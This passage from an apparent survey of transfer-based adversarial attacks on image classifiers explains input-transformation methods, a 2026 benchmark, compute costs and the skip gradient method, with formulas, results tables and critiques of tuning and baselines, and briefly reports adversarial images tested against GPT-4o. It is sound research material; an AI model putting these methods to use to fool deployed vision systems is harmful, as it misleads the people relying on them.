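Averaging helps because each random transformation adds noise to the gradient. Suppose that a pixel's derivative is normally distributed over all possible transformations, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw is positive, like the mean, 58% of the time. The average of 20 independent draws is positive 81% of the time, and the average of 200 almost always is. But this mean is for the surrogate, and other models may not share it, so extra copies should eventually stop helping.

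Zhu, Zhang and colleagues observed roughly this with their own attack in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*. Increasing the number of copies per step from 1 to 20 raised mean success on nine other models from 75.7% to 91.1%, while going from 20 to 50 added only 1.5 points.

### Changing the whole image

**Translation invariance (TI or TIM).** This method looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted versions of the image, without computing a gradient for each one. Let $T_{ij}$ shift the image by $i$ pixels across and $j$ down, with weights $w_{ij}$ that favour small shifts. The gradient of the weighted average loss is

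$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, \nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = T_{ij}(x)}\right).$$

The reverse shift $T_{-i,-j}$ appears because the backward pass has to return each derivative to the pixel it came from. TI then assumes that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is about the same array of numbers as the gradient at the original:

$$\approx \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right) = W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

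A weighted sum of shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so the attacker computes one gradient and blurs it with a kernel $W$, usually a Gaussian. A kernel of 7 by 7 pixels replaces 49 shifted copies. Zhou, Li and colleagues use this size for TI in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*.

Blurring the gradient makes neighbouring pixels move together. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.2, a kernel with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 changes the middle derivative to 0.125, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it.

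The approximation is weaker than it looks because its usual justification, that convolutional networks are nearly invariant to small shifts, does not support blurring the gradient. If a network were completely invariant, its gradient would shift with the image. Shifting the gradient back would then recover the original, and averaging would blur nothing. The blur follows only if the gradient stays in place when the image shifts.

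Shifting the image itself also gives different results from TI. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026), TI fooled a ViT on 31.6% of images made on ResNet-50, while averaging over 20 shifted copies fooled it on 43.0%. The shifts were up to about 90 pixels, much larger than a small kernel can cover, so the comparison doesn't directly test TI's approximation.

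**Scale invariance (SIM).** Scale here refers to brightness. The attacker divides all pixel values by successive powers of two and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(x / 2^i, y)$$

With five copies, a white pixel's value falls from 255 to about 16 in the darkest copy. The method relies on the network's loss staying about the same as the image gets darker.

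**Diversity ensemble (DEM).** Zou and colleagues also introduced DEM in the paper where they enlarged the canvas for diverse inputs. At each step, DEM makes several resized and padded images instead of one, each with a different resizing factor, and averages their gradients. It is close to DI2-FGSM with more copies and a wider range of sizes.

**Perspective (PIA).** The perspective-invariant attack of Liang and colleagues redraws the picture as if the viewer had moved. A pixel at $(u, v)$ goes to

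$$u' = \frac{c_1 u + c_2 v + c_3}{D}, \qquad v' = \frac{c_4 u + c_5 v + c_6}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + c_7 u + c_8 v.$$

Moving the four corners of the image supplies eight equations, enough to solve for the eight unknown coefficients. In 40% of draws, the attack moves all four corners independently, by up to about 90 pixels in each direction on a 299-pixel image. It turns the image into a parallelogram in 30% of draws, turns it into another rectangle in 20%, and only shifts it in 10%. The attack averages over 20 copies per step.

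With ResNet-50 as the source model, PIA fooled ViT on 60.0% of images, compared with 29.7% for diverse inputs. Perspective changes alone did better than shifts alone, and mixing the two did best. The 60.0% is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of only 34.5% on the same ViT for a combination listed as "MI-PIA", since the main tests also use momentum.

### Mixing in other images and changing frequencies

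Admix adds a faint copy of a picture from another category while keeping the original label. It combines this with the darkening from SIM:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x J\left((x + \eta x'_j) / 2^i, \, y\right)$$

Here $x'_j$ is one of $n$ other images and $\eta$ is small. With $\eta = 0.2$, a pixel of value 100 becomes 140, before any darkening, if the pixel at the same position in the other image is 200. Each step computes one gradient for every combination of mixed-in image and brightness level, so three images and five levels take 15 gradients.

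The spectrum simulation method (SSM, or SSA in some papers) works on frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. SSM adds random noise $\xi$ to the image, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor and converts the result back:

$$T(x) = \operatorname{IDCT}\left(\operatorname{DCT}(x + \xi) \odot M\right)$$

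At the usual setting, the factors in $M$ range from 0.5 to 1.5. Objects stay where they are, but coarse shapes and fine textures become stronger or weaker relative to each other.

### Changing parts of the image separately

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into a grid, typically two by two, shuffles the blocks and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. The structure-invariant attack (SIA) uses a three-by-three grid, leaves the blocks in place and applies a separately chosen random transformation to each, so one part of a dog might be flipped and another darkened. Both methods average gradients over 20 transformed copies in the settings Zhou and colleagues used.

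The deformation-constrained warping attack (DeCoWA) bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the old one:

$$T(x)(u, v) = x\left(u + a(u,v), \; v + b(u,v)\right)$$

The displacements $a$ and $b$ vary smoothly across the picture, and a constraint keeps the object recognisable. The constraint probably matters, because more freedom to distort the picture did not improve transfer in tests by Liang and colleagues. When they made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on ConViT, another vision transformer, an ordinary elastic warp succeeded on only 23.0% of images, a smoother warp on 37.5%, and perspective changes on 49.3%. Momentum alone succeeded on 13.7%.

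Zhou and colleagues' spatial invariance diversity (SID) attack changes an image both locally and globally. It divides the image into four blocks and, with probability 0.5, mixes a block with a miniature of the whole image, either by blending the two equally or by combining the block's coarse patterns with the miniature's fine ones. It also applies random flips, shrinks the result, and pads it back to full size at a random position. Copy $n$ of $N$ shrinks to $1 - 0.1n/N$ of its width, so 20 copies range from 99.5% to 90% of full width.

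With adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, SID fooled ViT-B on 58.1% of images, compared with 47.0% for BSR and 46.4% for SIA, which used the same number of copies. Diverse inputs reached 23.8%, but used only one copy per step. In a separate, fairer test, Zhou and colleagues gave diverse inputs as many copies as SID and switched off SID's block mixing. SID's range of sizes still gave higher success rates on several models.

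A newer attack stretches and shrinks strips of the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, call it FRO. It cuts each side of the picture at two random points, gives each of the three strips a random score $s_i$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and resizes strip $i$ to the length

$$\hat l_i = \operatorname{round}\left(L \cdot \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\right),$$

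where $L$ is the length of the side. On a side of 224 pixels, scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 give strips of 45, 90 and 90 pixels. That is one too many, so the attack trims a pixel. It then tilts the whole picture by up to 15 degrees in perspective. With 21 copies per step and ResNet-18 as the surrogate, FRO fooled ViT on 69.1% of images.

### Learning or combining transformations

Learning to Transform (L2T), the attack by Zhu and colleagues, chooses its transformations while it runs. Its pool holds 100 operations: ten kinds, such as rotation, cropping and mixing, each with ten settings. At every step it samples ten chains of two operations, averages their gradients and updates the image. It then adjusts the probability $p_o$ of drawing each operation:

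$$p_o \leftarrow p_o + \rho \sum_{l} J(\varphi_l(x^{adv}), y) \, \frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o}$$

$P(\varphi_l)$ is the probability of drawing chain $\varphi_l$, which is the product of the probabilities of its operations. For a chain of two different operations $a$ and $b$, the derivative of $P(\varphi_l)$ with respect to $p_a$ is $p_b$. Operations in chains with a high loss therefore become more likely at the next step. The attacker can only compute the loss on the surrogate, and a chain can raise this loss just by making the image hard to recognise.

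Zhu and colleagues report a large benefit from learning which transformations to use. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T averaged 90.0%, compared with 52.4% for transformations chosen at random. Learning alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With a single chain per step, ten steps provide very little information for the update, yet L2T still averaged 75.7% on other models. The random version may have differed in some other way, such as the number of copies.

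Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS) does away with learning and samples very widely. It combines various transformations $T_i$ with small random perturbations $\xi_j$ of the image and averages over the combinations:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(T_i(x^{adv} + \xi_j), y)$$

Splitting a fixed number of copies between methods combines them with less computation. Liang and colleagues drew each of their 20 copies from PIA or SID with equal probability. The success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT was 64.5%, compared with 60.0% for PIA alone and 58.1% for SID alone. Adding BSR and SIA to the mixture did not improve it further.

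### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran 19 input transformations under shared settings in their February 2026 benchmark. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MI-FGSM as the default base attack. The test set was 1,000 ImageNet-style images resized to 224 pixels, and attacks had a perturbation budget of 16 and took ten steps of 1.6. The undefended targets were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark did not include combinations of attacks from different categories.

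The table below gives the success rate on ViT, the mean over the seven undefended targets (calculated from the individual figures), and the benchmark's published average.

| Attack | ViT | Mean of seven undefended targets | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (no transformation) | 14.5% | 34.3% | 38.3% |
| TIM | 15.3% | 31.1% | 38.8% |
| SIM | 24.5% | 48.5% | 47.9% |
| DIM | 27.5% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
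| Admix | 32.5% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| DEM | 48.2% | 76.4% | 68.1% |
| SIA | 50.0% | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| SSM | 50.7% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| BSR | 54.3% | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| DeCoWA | 59.8% | 81.8% | 74.4% |
| L2T | 63.2% | 85.5% | 76.4% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 96.5% | 91.2% |

The printed average is a poor measure of transfer because its 13 models include the surrogate, which almost every attack fools, and five defences. For MI-FGSM, the surrogate contributes 7.7 of the 38.3 points. Including the defences also changes the ranking. TIM scores slightly higher than MI-FGSM in the printed average but lower across the undefended targets taken together. The order of DeCoWA and BSR reverses in the same way.

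The ranking of methods also varies across undefended targets. DeCoWA beats BSR on VGG-16 (98.7% to 96.8%) but loses to it on PiT (63.9% to 79.9%). BSR, DeCoWA, L2T and OPS all exceed 90% on every convolutional target, so these targets now barely distinguish the best methods. Most of the remaining difference is on transformers, where OPS scores far higher than the others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that input transformations often outperform attacks that only change how the gradient is computed. MEF, which samples points near the current image and looks for a region where the loss is flat, is one strong exception. It fooled ViT on 68.4% of images, more than any transformation except OPS.

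### What each attack costs

Every attack in the benchmark runs for ten steps, but a step can require anywhere from one gradient computation to hundreds. These are the settings that Liang et al., Zhou et al. and Zhu et al. report, with the total number of gradients over ten steps.

| Attack | Copies per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, DIM, TIM | 1 | 10 |
| SIM | 5 | 50 |
| SSM, SIA, BSR, SID, PIA | 20 | 200 |
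| OPS | 200 | 2,000 |
| L2T | 10 to 225 | 100 to 2,250 |

L2T has a range because the papers disagree. Zhu and colleagues sample ten chains per step by default, while Liang and colleagues count a variable number of copies, up to 225. L2T also needs extra forward passes to update its probabilities.

If the benchmark used these settings, OPS used ten times as many gradients as SIA or BSR and 200 times as many as DIM. On Liang and colleagues' graphics card, PIA took 0.74 seconds per image, OPS took 6.3 and L2T took 8.1.

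### Does the ranking survive an equal budget?

Liu and colleagues compared six attacks using the same number of copies per step for each, and varied that number from 10 to 101. The surrogate was ResNet-18. The table shows the results for four of the attacks against CaiT, a vision transformer.

| Attack | 10 copies | 26 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 54.0% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| DeCoWA | 56.3% | 65.3% | 72.7% |
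| OPS | 55.0% | 70.9% | 82.6% |
| FRO | 73.5% | 80.4% | 85.0% |

With ten copies, OPS loses its lead and performs about as well as SIA. It gains much more from extra copies than the others do, and by 101 copies it is second only to FRO. So a large part of its advantage in the benchmark probably comes from computation, but its transformations also make better use of that computation. An attacker would have reason to choose OPS only if they could compute more than a few dozen gradients per step.

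The other two attacks in the test were SID and component-wise transformation (CWT), another local method. Their scores are uncertain because two tables in the paper are inconsistent. With the same surrogate and 21 copies, SID's success rate on ViT is 62.2% in one table and 46.4% in the other.

The ranking also depends on the surrogate. At 21 copies, OPS was the best of the six against ViT when Liu and colleagues used ResNet-101 (72.9%) and the worst when they used Inception-v3 (42.8%). Liang and colleagues compared BSR and SIA at 20 copies each and found BSR ahead on ViT when the surrogate was ResNet-50 (48.8% to 45.6%) but behind when it was Inception-v3 (44.8% to 47.6%).

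None of these tests repeats the whole benchmark with equal compute for each method. Liu and colleagues left out DEM, SSM, BSR and L2T, so it is unknown whether L2T would still rank second.

Attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. Liu and colleagues measured 8.2 seconds per image for SID with 21 copies, while Liang and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds with 20 copies on the same model of graphics card. The version of SID that Liu and colleagues ran processes its copies largely one after another, whereas FRO processes them together, which is faster but takes more memory. Some of the reported speed differences therefore come from how the programs were written rather than from the methods themselves.

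### Weak baselines and favourable tuning

Wang and colleagues complain that many papers compare a new attack with weak alternatives. Some transformation papers leave out strong earlier transformations, and some compare their methods with attacks that only alter the gradient. Their main example is DEM, which several later methods fail to beat despite averaging over multiple copies. On the seven undefended targets, nine of the 15 methods listed after DEM, including Admix and SSM, do worse than it. A paper that compares its attack only with DIM can therefore report a large improvement even if the attack does worse than DEM.

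The newest papers avoid part of this problem by matching the number of copies among their main competitors. But they tune their own attacks in a way that favours them and that a real attacker could not use against a hidden target. Liang and colleagues chose the size of PIA's distortions and the mixture of corner movements by testing them on the same eight models as in their main results. Liu and colleagues chose FRO's settings by its success on target models, while most competing attacks ran with settings from a shared library.

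This matters most when the lead is small. PIA averages 82.9% from ResNet-50 and SID averages 82.2%, with the surrogate included in both. Over five runs against ViT, PIA averaged 60.3% and SID 57.9%, with standard deviations below half a point, so randomness in the choice of transformations doesn't explain that gap. But the runs used the same 1,000 images and the same tuned settings, so they don't show how PIA would do against models not used in the tuning.

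Tests on commercial systems also need to measure how often the system fails on unaltered images. Liang and colleagues showed GPT-4o 100 adversarial images generated using ResNet-50, asked it to name the main object, and had another language model judge the answers. GPT-4o failed on 54 images from SID, 58 from PIA and 67 from the mixture of the two. These results show which attack did better, but the published table has no row for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of the failures the attacks caused.

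## The skip gradient method in residual networks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the skip gradient method (SGM) in *Skip Connections Matter*. It changes the backward pass, in which the surrogate computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels. Unlike input transformations, it does not alter the image that enters the surrogate. SGM is designed for networks with skip connections, such as the ResNets and DenseNets that many attackers use as surrogates, and it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM.

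### Residual blocks and the paths through them

In a plain network, each layer replaces the output of the layer before it. A residual network groups its layers into blocks. In each block, a few layers (the residual module) compute a correction $f(z)$ to the block's input $z$, while a direct path around them (the skip connection) carries $z$ forward unchanged. The block then adds the two:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

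This design comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets because adding layers to very deep plain networks raised their training error. The extra layers could have avoided this by copying their input, but it is apparently hard to train a stack of nonlinear layers to do so. A residual block can copy its input easily, because $z$ passes through unchanged if the weights of the residual module go to zero.

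The skip connection also gives the gradient a direct way back. Suppose for simplicity that each $z$ is a single number. The derivative of $z + f(z)$ is $1 + f'$, so the chain rule for three blocks gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + f_3')(1 + f_2')(1 + f_1').$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns this product into a sum of eight terms:

$$1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_3' + f_2' f_1' + f_3' f_1' + f_3' f_2' + f_3' f_2' f_1'$$

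Each term corresponds to one path back through the network. At every block, the gradient goes either around the residual module, which contributes a factor of 1, or through it, which contributes $f'$. The term $f_3' f_1'$, for example, belongs to the path through the third and first modules that skips the second. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, so ResNet-50, with 16 blocks, has 65,536.

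In a real network, $z$ is a large array, $f'$ is a matrix of derivatives and the 1 is an identity matrix, but the expansion works the same way. (A few ResNet blocks change the size of the array and need a small linear layer on the skip connection, so their factor isn't exactly 1.)

Wu and colleagues took this view of residual networks from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). According to *On residual network depth* (2025), the same view offers an explanation of why very deep residual networks can be trained, namely that relatively short paths dominate the gradient. SGM further increases the relative weight of short paths.

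### What the decay factor does

SGM multiplies the gradient by a decay factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, each time it passes back through a residual module. The gradient on the skip connection keeps its full size:

$$\nabla_x^{\text{SGM}} J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L} \left[\prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left(1 + \gamma f_{i+1}'\right)\right] \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

The last factor covers any layers before the first block. A path through $k$ residual modules is scaled by $\gamma$ once per module, so its weight is $\gamma^k$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary gradient, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the path that skips every module remains.

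One step of the attack goes like this:

1. Run the current image through the surrogate as usual and compute the loss.
2. Send the gradient back. At each block, pass one copy along the skip connection unchanged, pass another through the residual module and multiply it by $\gamma$, then add the two.
3. Use the resulting gradient to update the image, as in I-FGSM.

The forward pass doesn't change, so the surrogate's activations, predictions and loss are the same as without SGM. In software that computes gradients automatically, an attacker can get this effect by writing each block as

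$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \gamma f_{i+1}(z_i) + (1 - \gamma)\operatorname{sg}\left(f_{i+1}(z_i)\right),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ (for "stop gradient") tells the software to treat its argument as a constant in the backward pass. The two parts of $f$ add up to the original value, but only the part with $\gamma$ contributes to the derivative. Each step still takes one forward and one backward pass.

Wu and colleagues describe the decay as stronger for layers nearer the input. This holds on average, because a gradient that reaches an early block may already have passed through many residual modules. But the weight of any single path depends only on how many modules it crosses, so a path through only the first module has the same weight, $\gamma$, as a path through only the last.

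If the surrogate has three blocks and $f' = 1$ at every block, all eight paths are equally strong. The table shows how $\gamma = 0.5$ redistributes the gradient among them.

| Modules on the path | Number of paths | Share of ordinary gradient | Share with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.7% |

The weights now sum to $1.5^3 = 3.375$ instead of 8, so the all-skip path has about 29.6% of the total weight and the path through all three modules has about 3.7%. The effect grows with depth. In a network with 16 blocks, if all paths are equally strong before scaling by $\gamma$, the average path, weighted by its share of the gradient, passes through 8 modules in the ordinary gradient, 5.3 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.2$.

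In this example, though, SGM wouldn't change the attack, because the attack uses only the sign of the sum, and every term is positive with or without the decay. SGM can change that sign when some paths contribute positive terms and others contribute negative ones.

I-FGSM and SGM can change a block's input in opposite directions even when there is only one residual block. Suppose $f' = -1.5$, so that the residual module's negative derivative outweighs the skip connection's derivative of $1$. The ordinary gradient factor is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it becomes $1 - 0.75 = +0.25$. Any $\gamma$ below two thirds flips the sign in this example. If the loss rises with the block's output, I-FGSM then lowers the block's input, while SGM raises it.

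The true slope on the surrogate is still $-0.5$, so a small SGM step in this example lowers the surrogate's loss. Like momentum, SGM gives up some progress on the surrogate and is meant to find a direction that works better on other models. Over repeated steps, it still fools the surrogate almost as often as PGD does. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SGM fooled ResNet-152 on 99.87% of the images made on it, compared with 99.91% for PGD.

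SGM even helps on the surrogate itself when the attack takes a single large step. Adding it to FGSM raised white-box success from 71.53% to 76.90% on ResNet-152 and from 81.51% to 87.73% on DenseNet-201. Wu and colleagues argue that the gradient at the original image becomes unreliable over a long step, but the part from the skip connections stays reliable for longer. Consistent with this, they found no benefit for perturbation budgets below about 2, where the ordinary gradient is accurate enough.

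### From one ResNet-18 test to eight surrogates

Wu and colleagues first experimented on the last three blocks of ResNet-18. They ran I-FGSM on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16, sending the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module at chosen blocks. They then tested the resulting images on VGG19, which has no skip connections. Skipping the last two residual modules raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%, while sending the gradient through all three modules gave the lowest rate.

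In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, an extended version of the SGM paper, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) report that attacks succeed less often if the whole gradient goes through skip connections. They argue that such a gradient carries very little information about the image. SGM therefore shrinks the contribution of the residual modules without removing it.

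The next test compared PGD with and without SGM on eight surrogates, using ten steps of size 2 and $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. The target was Inception-v3, which has no skip connections.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks or dense layers | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.9 |
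| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.5 |

In a DenseNet, each layer appends its output to all the earlier features instead of adding it to them, so later layers receive the earlier features directly. SGM treats DenseNets similarly, leaving the gradient on the copied features unchanged and multiplying the gradient through the new layer by $\gamma$.

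The gains are far larger than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues repeated each attack five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were all below one percentage point. The absolute success rates are less certain, because all eight surrogates classified the 5,000 images correctly before the attack, but Wu and colleagues didn't require this of Inception-v3 or the other targets. This raises the success rate of every attack, so it matters less when comparing attacks.

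### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that the more skip connections a surrogate has, the better its adversarial images transfer. The SGM results within each family fit this conclusion, because ResNet-34 transfers better than ResNet-18, and transfer improves with depth among the three larger ResNets and among the three DenseNets.

The number of blocks does not predict transferability well across families. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 blocks, but with SGM, ResNet-34 transfers 6.7 points better than ResNet-50. It also beats ResNet-101, which has about twice as many blocks. The two smaller ResNets use blocks of two ordinary convolutions, while the three larger ones use "bottleneck" blocks, which squeeze the features into fewer channels and then expand them again. The kind of block therefore evidently matters as well as the number.

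Within a family, a network with more skip connections also has more layers and weights, and usually classifies clean images better. Any of these could affect transfer. Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of depth depends on the target. Shallow surrogates transferred better against VGG19, which is fairly shallow, and the older attacks succeeded less often as the ResNets got deeper. Deeper surrogates tended to do better against Inception-v3 and the much deeper SENet-154. Wu and colleagues suspect that similarity between surrogate and target explains the difference.

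The large gap between ResNets and DenseNets in the table is partly due to the choice of $\gamma$. Wu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ for all eight surrogates, but in their main tests they used 0.2 for ResNets, which work better with stronger decay. At 0.2, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rises from 44.84% to 57.22%, which cuts DenseNet-201's lead from 20.6 points to 8.3. DenseNet-201 already led by 9.5 points without SGM. With a suitable $\gamma$ for each surrogate, SGM therefore helps ResNet-152 about as much as it helps DenseNet-201 (30.7 points against 29.5), even though Wu and colleagues estimate that DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many skip connections.

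A fair test would vary the number of skip connections while holding depth, width and accuracy fixed. This is hard because very deep networks train badly without skip connections. There is also evidence that skip connections aren't essential. Wang, Mo and colleagues adapted SGM to Inception-v3 by weakening the gradient along its longer internal paths, and this also improved transfer.

SGM uses the skip connections in the attacker's surrogate model, and the target does not need any. The targets in Wu and colleagues' experiments include VGG19 and Inception-v3, which have none. Wu and colleagues call the effect an architectural weakness, but their experiments do not show that networks with skip connections are easier to fool. Removing skip connections from a target network would not stop an attacker from running SGM on a public ResNet.

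### Comparison with momentum and diverse inputs

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues compared SGM with earlier transfer attacks, all with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. Diverse inputs (DI) here means random resizing and padding without momentum. The table gives success rates for adversarial images generated on ResNet-152.

| Attack | VGG19 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
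|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.03% | 51.49% | 29.35% | 26.56% | 21.03% | 19.10% |
| Momentum | 65.42% | 75.79% | 53.07% | 50.22% | 43.32% | 41.71% |
| DI | 74.01% | 77.81% | 57.49% | 53.95% | 47.16% | 43.47% |
| SGM | 79.90% | 81.56% | 61.83% | 57.22% | 48.57% | 45.44% |

SGM outperforms PGD by 26 to 35 points. Its lead over DI is much smaller, ranging from 1.4 points on Inception-v4 to 5.9 on VGG19. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the lead over DI ranges from 2.6 to 10.3 points.

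The smaller leads could come from tuning. Wu and colleagues studied how $\gamma$ affects success on VGG19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3, three of the targets in the table, but ran DI with its original paper's settings. A transformation probability of 1, which Xie and colleagues recommend for unfamiliar targets, might have closed some of the gap.

Wu and colleagues also measured perturbation size as the root mean square change in pixel values, which was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for momentum. Momentum may succeed partly because it uses more of the perturbation budget, but this is a poor explanation for SGM's success, since SGM transferred better than momentum to all six targets with a much smaller perturbation.

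### Adding SGM to diverse inputs

DI and SGM act at different points of an attack step, so an attacker can use both at once. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L} \left[\prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left(1 + \gamma f_{i+1}'\right)\right] \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial T(x)} \, \frac{\partial T(x)}{\partial x},$$

with all derivatives computed at the transformed image $T(x)$. Momentum then accumulates these gradients as usual.

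Wu and colleagues combined SGM with momentum and DI, using DenseNet-201 as the source model. Momentum and DI alone fooled SENet-154 on 79.80% of the images. Adding SGM raised this to 89.86%, roughly halving the failure rate. The results were similar for the other target models.

| Target | Momentum and DI | Momentum, DI and SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 87.16% | 93.00% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.28% | 93.92% |
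| SENet-154 | 79.80% | 89.86% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.68% | 85.72% |
| Inception-v4 | 75.20% | 81.23% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 71.05% | 80.50% |

Without momentum, SGM added 12 to 21 points to DI on these targets. DI with SGM did better than DI with momentum on four of the six, and worse on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. As with momentum and DI, gains of this size suggest that SGM and DI improve transfer in at least partly different ways.

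Wang, Mo and colleagues found similar gains with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and $\gamma = 0.6$. On SENet-154, SGM raised the success of DI from 49.77% to 65.40%. It also helped newer transformations that already average over many copies of the image. For block shuffle and rotation, success rose from 81.56% to 90.67% on SENet-154 and from 51.98% to 69.91% on Visformer-S, a vision transformer. Success on ConViT-B, another transformer, nearly doubled but remained low, rising from 14.35% to 26.44%.

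One row of their ResNet-50 results looks unreliable. PGD with SGM fools ResNet-152 on 99.98% of images, a rate normally seen only when the surrogate and the target are the same model. In the same table, the stronger momentum and DI attacks reach only 87.49% and 89.71% on ResNet-152, even with SGM added. The unreliable row may include results for images made on ResNet-152. The results for DI and for block shuffle and rotation don't show this problem.

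### Other ways to change the backward pass

Several other attacks also leave the forward pass unchanged and alter the gradient. The best known is linear backpropagation (LinBP), from *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020). Most of these networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the ordinary backward pass, ReLU passes the gradient unchanged where its input was positive and blocks it where its input was negative. LinBP sends the gradient back as if there were no ReLU.

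The motivation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial images transfer because networks behave largely linearly. If so, images made with a more linear gradient should transfer better. According to *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021), an attacker may also remove the ReLU derivatives only from a chosen layer onwards.

A residual block with two layers of weights makes the difference from SGM easy to see. Let the block compute $z_{i+1} = z_i + W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\sigma(W_i^{\top} z_i)$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU, and let $D_i$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The three methods use these derivatives for the block:

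| Method | Derivative of the block |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $1 + W_i D_i W_{i+1}$ |
| SGM | $1 + \gamma\, W_i D_i W_{i+1}$ |
| LinBP | $1 + \alpha_i\, W_i W_{i+1}$ |

The scaling factor $\alpha_i$ is computed from the gradients with and without ReLU. SGM shrinks the residual module's contribution to the gradient without changing its direction, whereas LinBP changes the direction because it also passes the gradient through inactive units.

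For example, the module $f(z) = 0.8\,\sigma(z) + 2\,\sigma(-z)$ has two units. At $z = 1$, the first is active and the second is not, so the ordinary derivative is 0.8. SGM with $\gamma = 0.5$ reduces it to 0.4. LinBP also includes the second unit's contribution of $-2$, so its derivative is $-1.2$ before scaling. SGM cannot produce this result with any choice of $\gamma$, because an inactive unit contributes nothing to the gradient that SGM scales.

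LinBP also works on networks without skip connections, such as VGG, where SGM in its original form does not apply. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains that LinBP's forward and backward passes correspond to two different functions. The same is true of SGM for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the attack computes the network's loss but follows a direction that is not the gradient of that loss.

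Other methods overlap with SGM to varying degrees. Backward propagation attack (BPA) lets more of the gradient through by using smoother derivatives for ReLU and for max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. Masking unimportant parameters (MUP) estimates the importance of each of the surrogate's weights and masks the least important ones. Intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) scales the residual modules, as SGM does, but also replaces ReLU with a smoother function and searches automatically for the best settings of both. Learning to learn transferable attack (LLTA) learns its decay factors and combines them with random resizing and padding.

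### SGM in the 2026 benchmark

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested SGM as one of the model-related attacks, under the same settings as the input transformations. The table lists SGM and the related methods, with MI-FGSM and diverse inputs (DIM) for comparison.

| Attack | ViT | Mean of seven undefended targets | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 34.3% | 38.3% |
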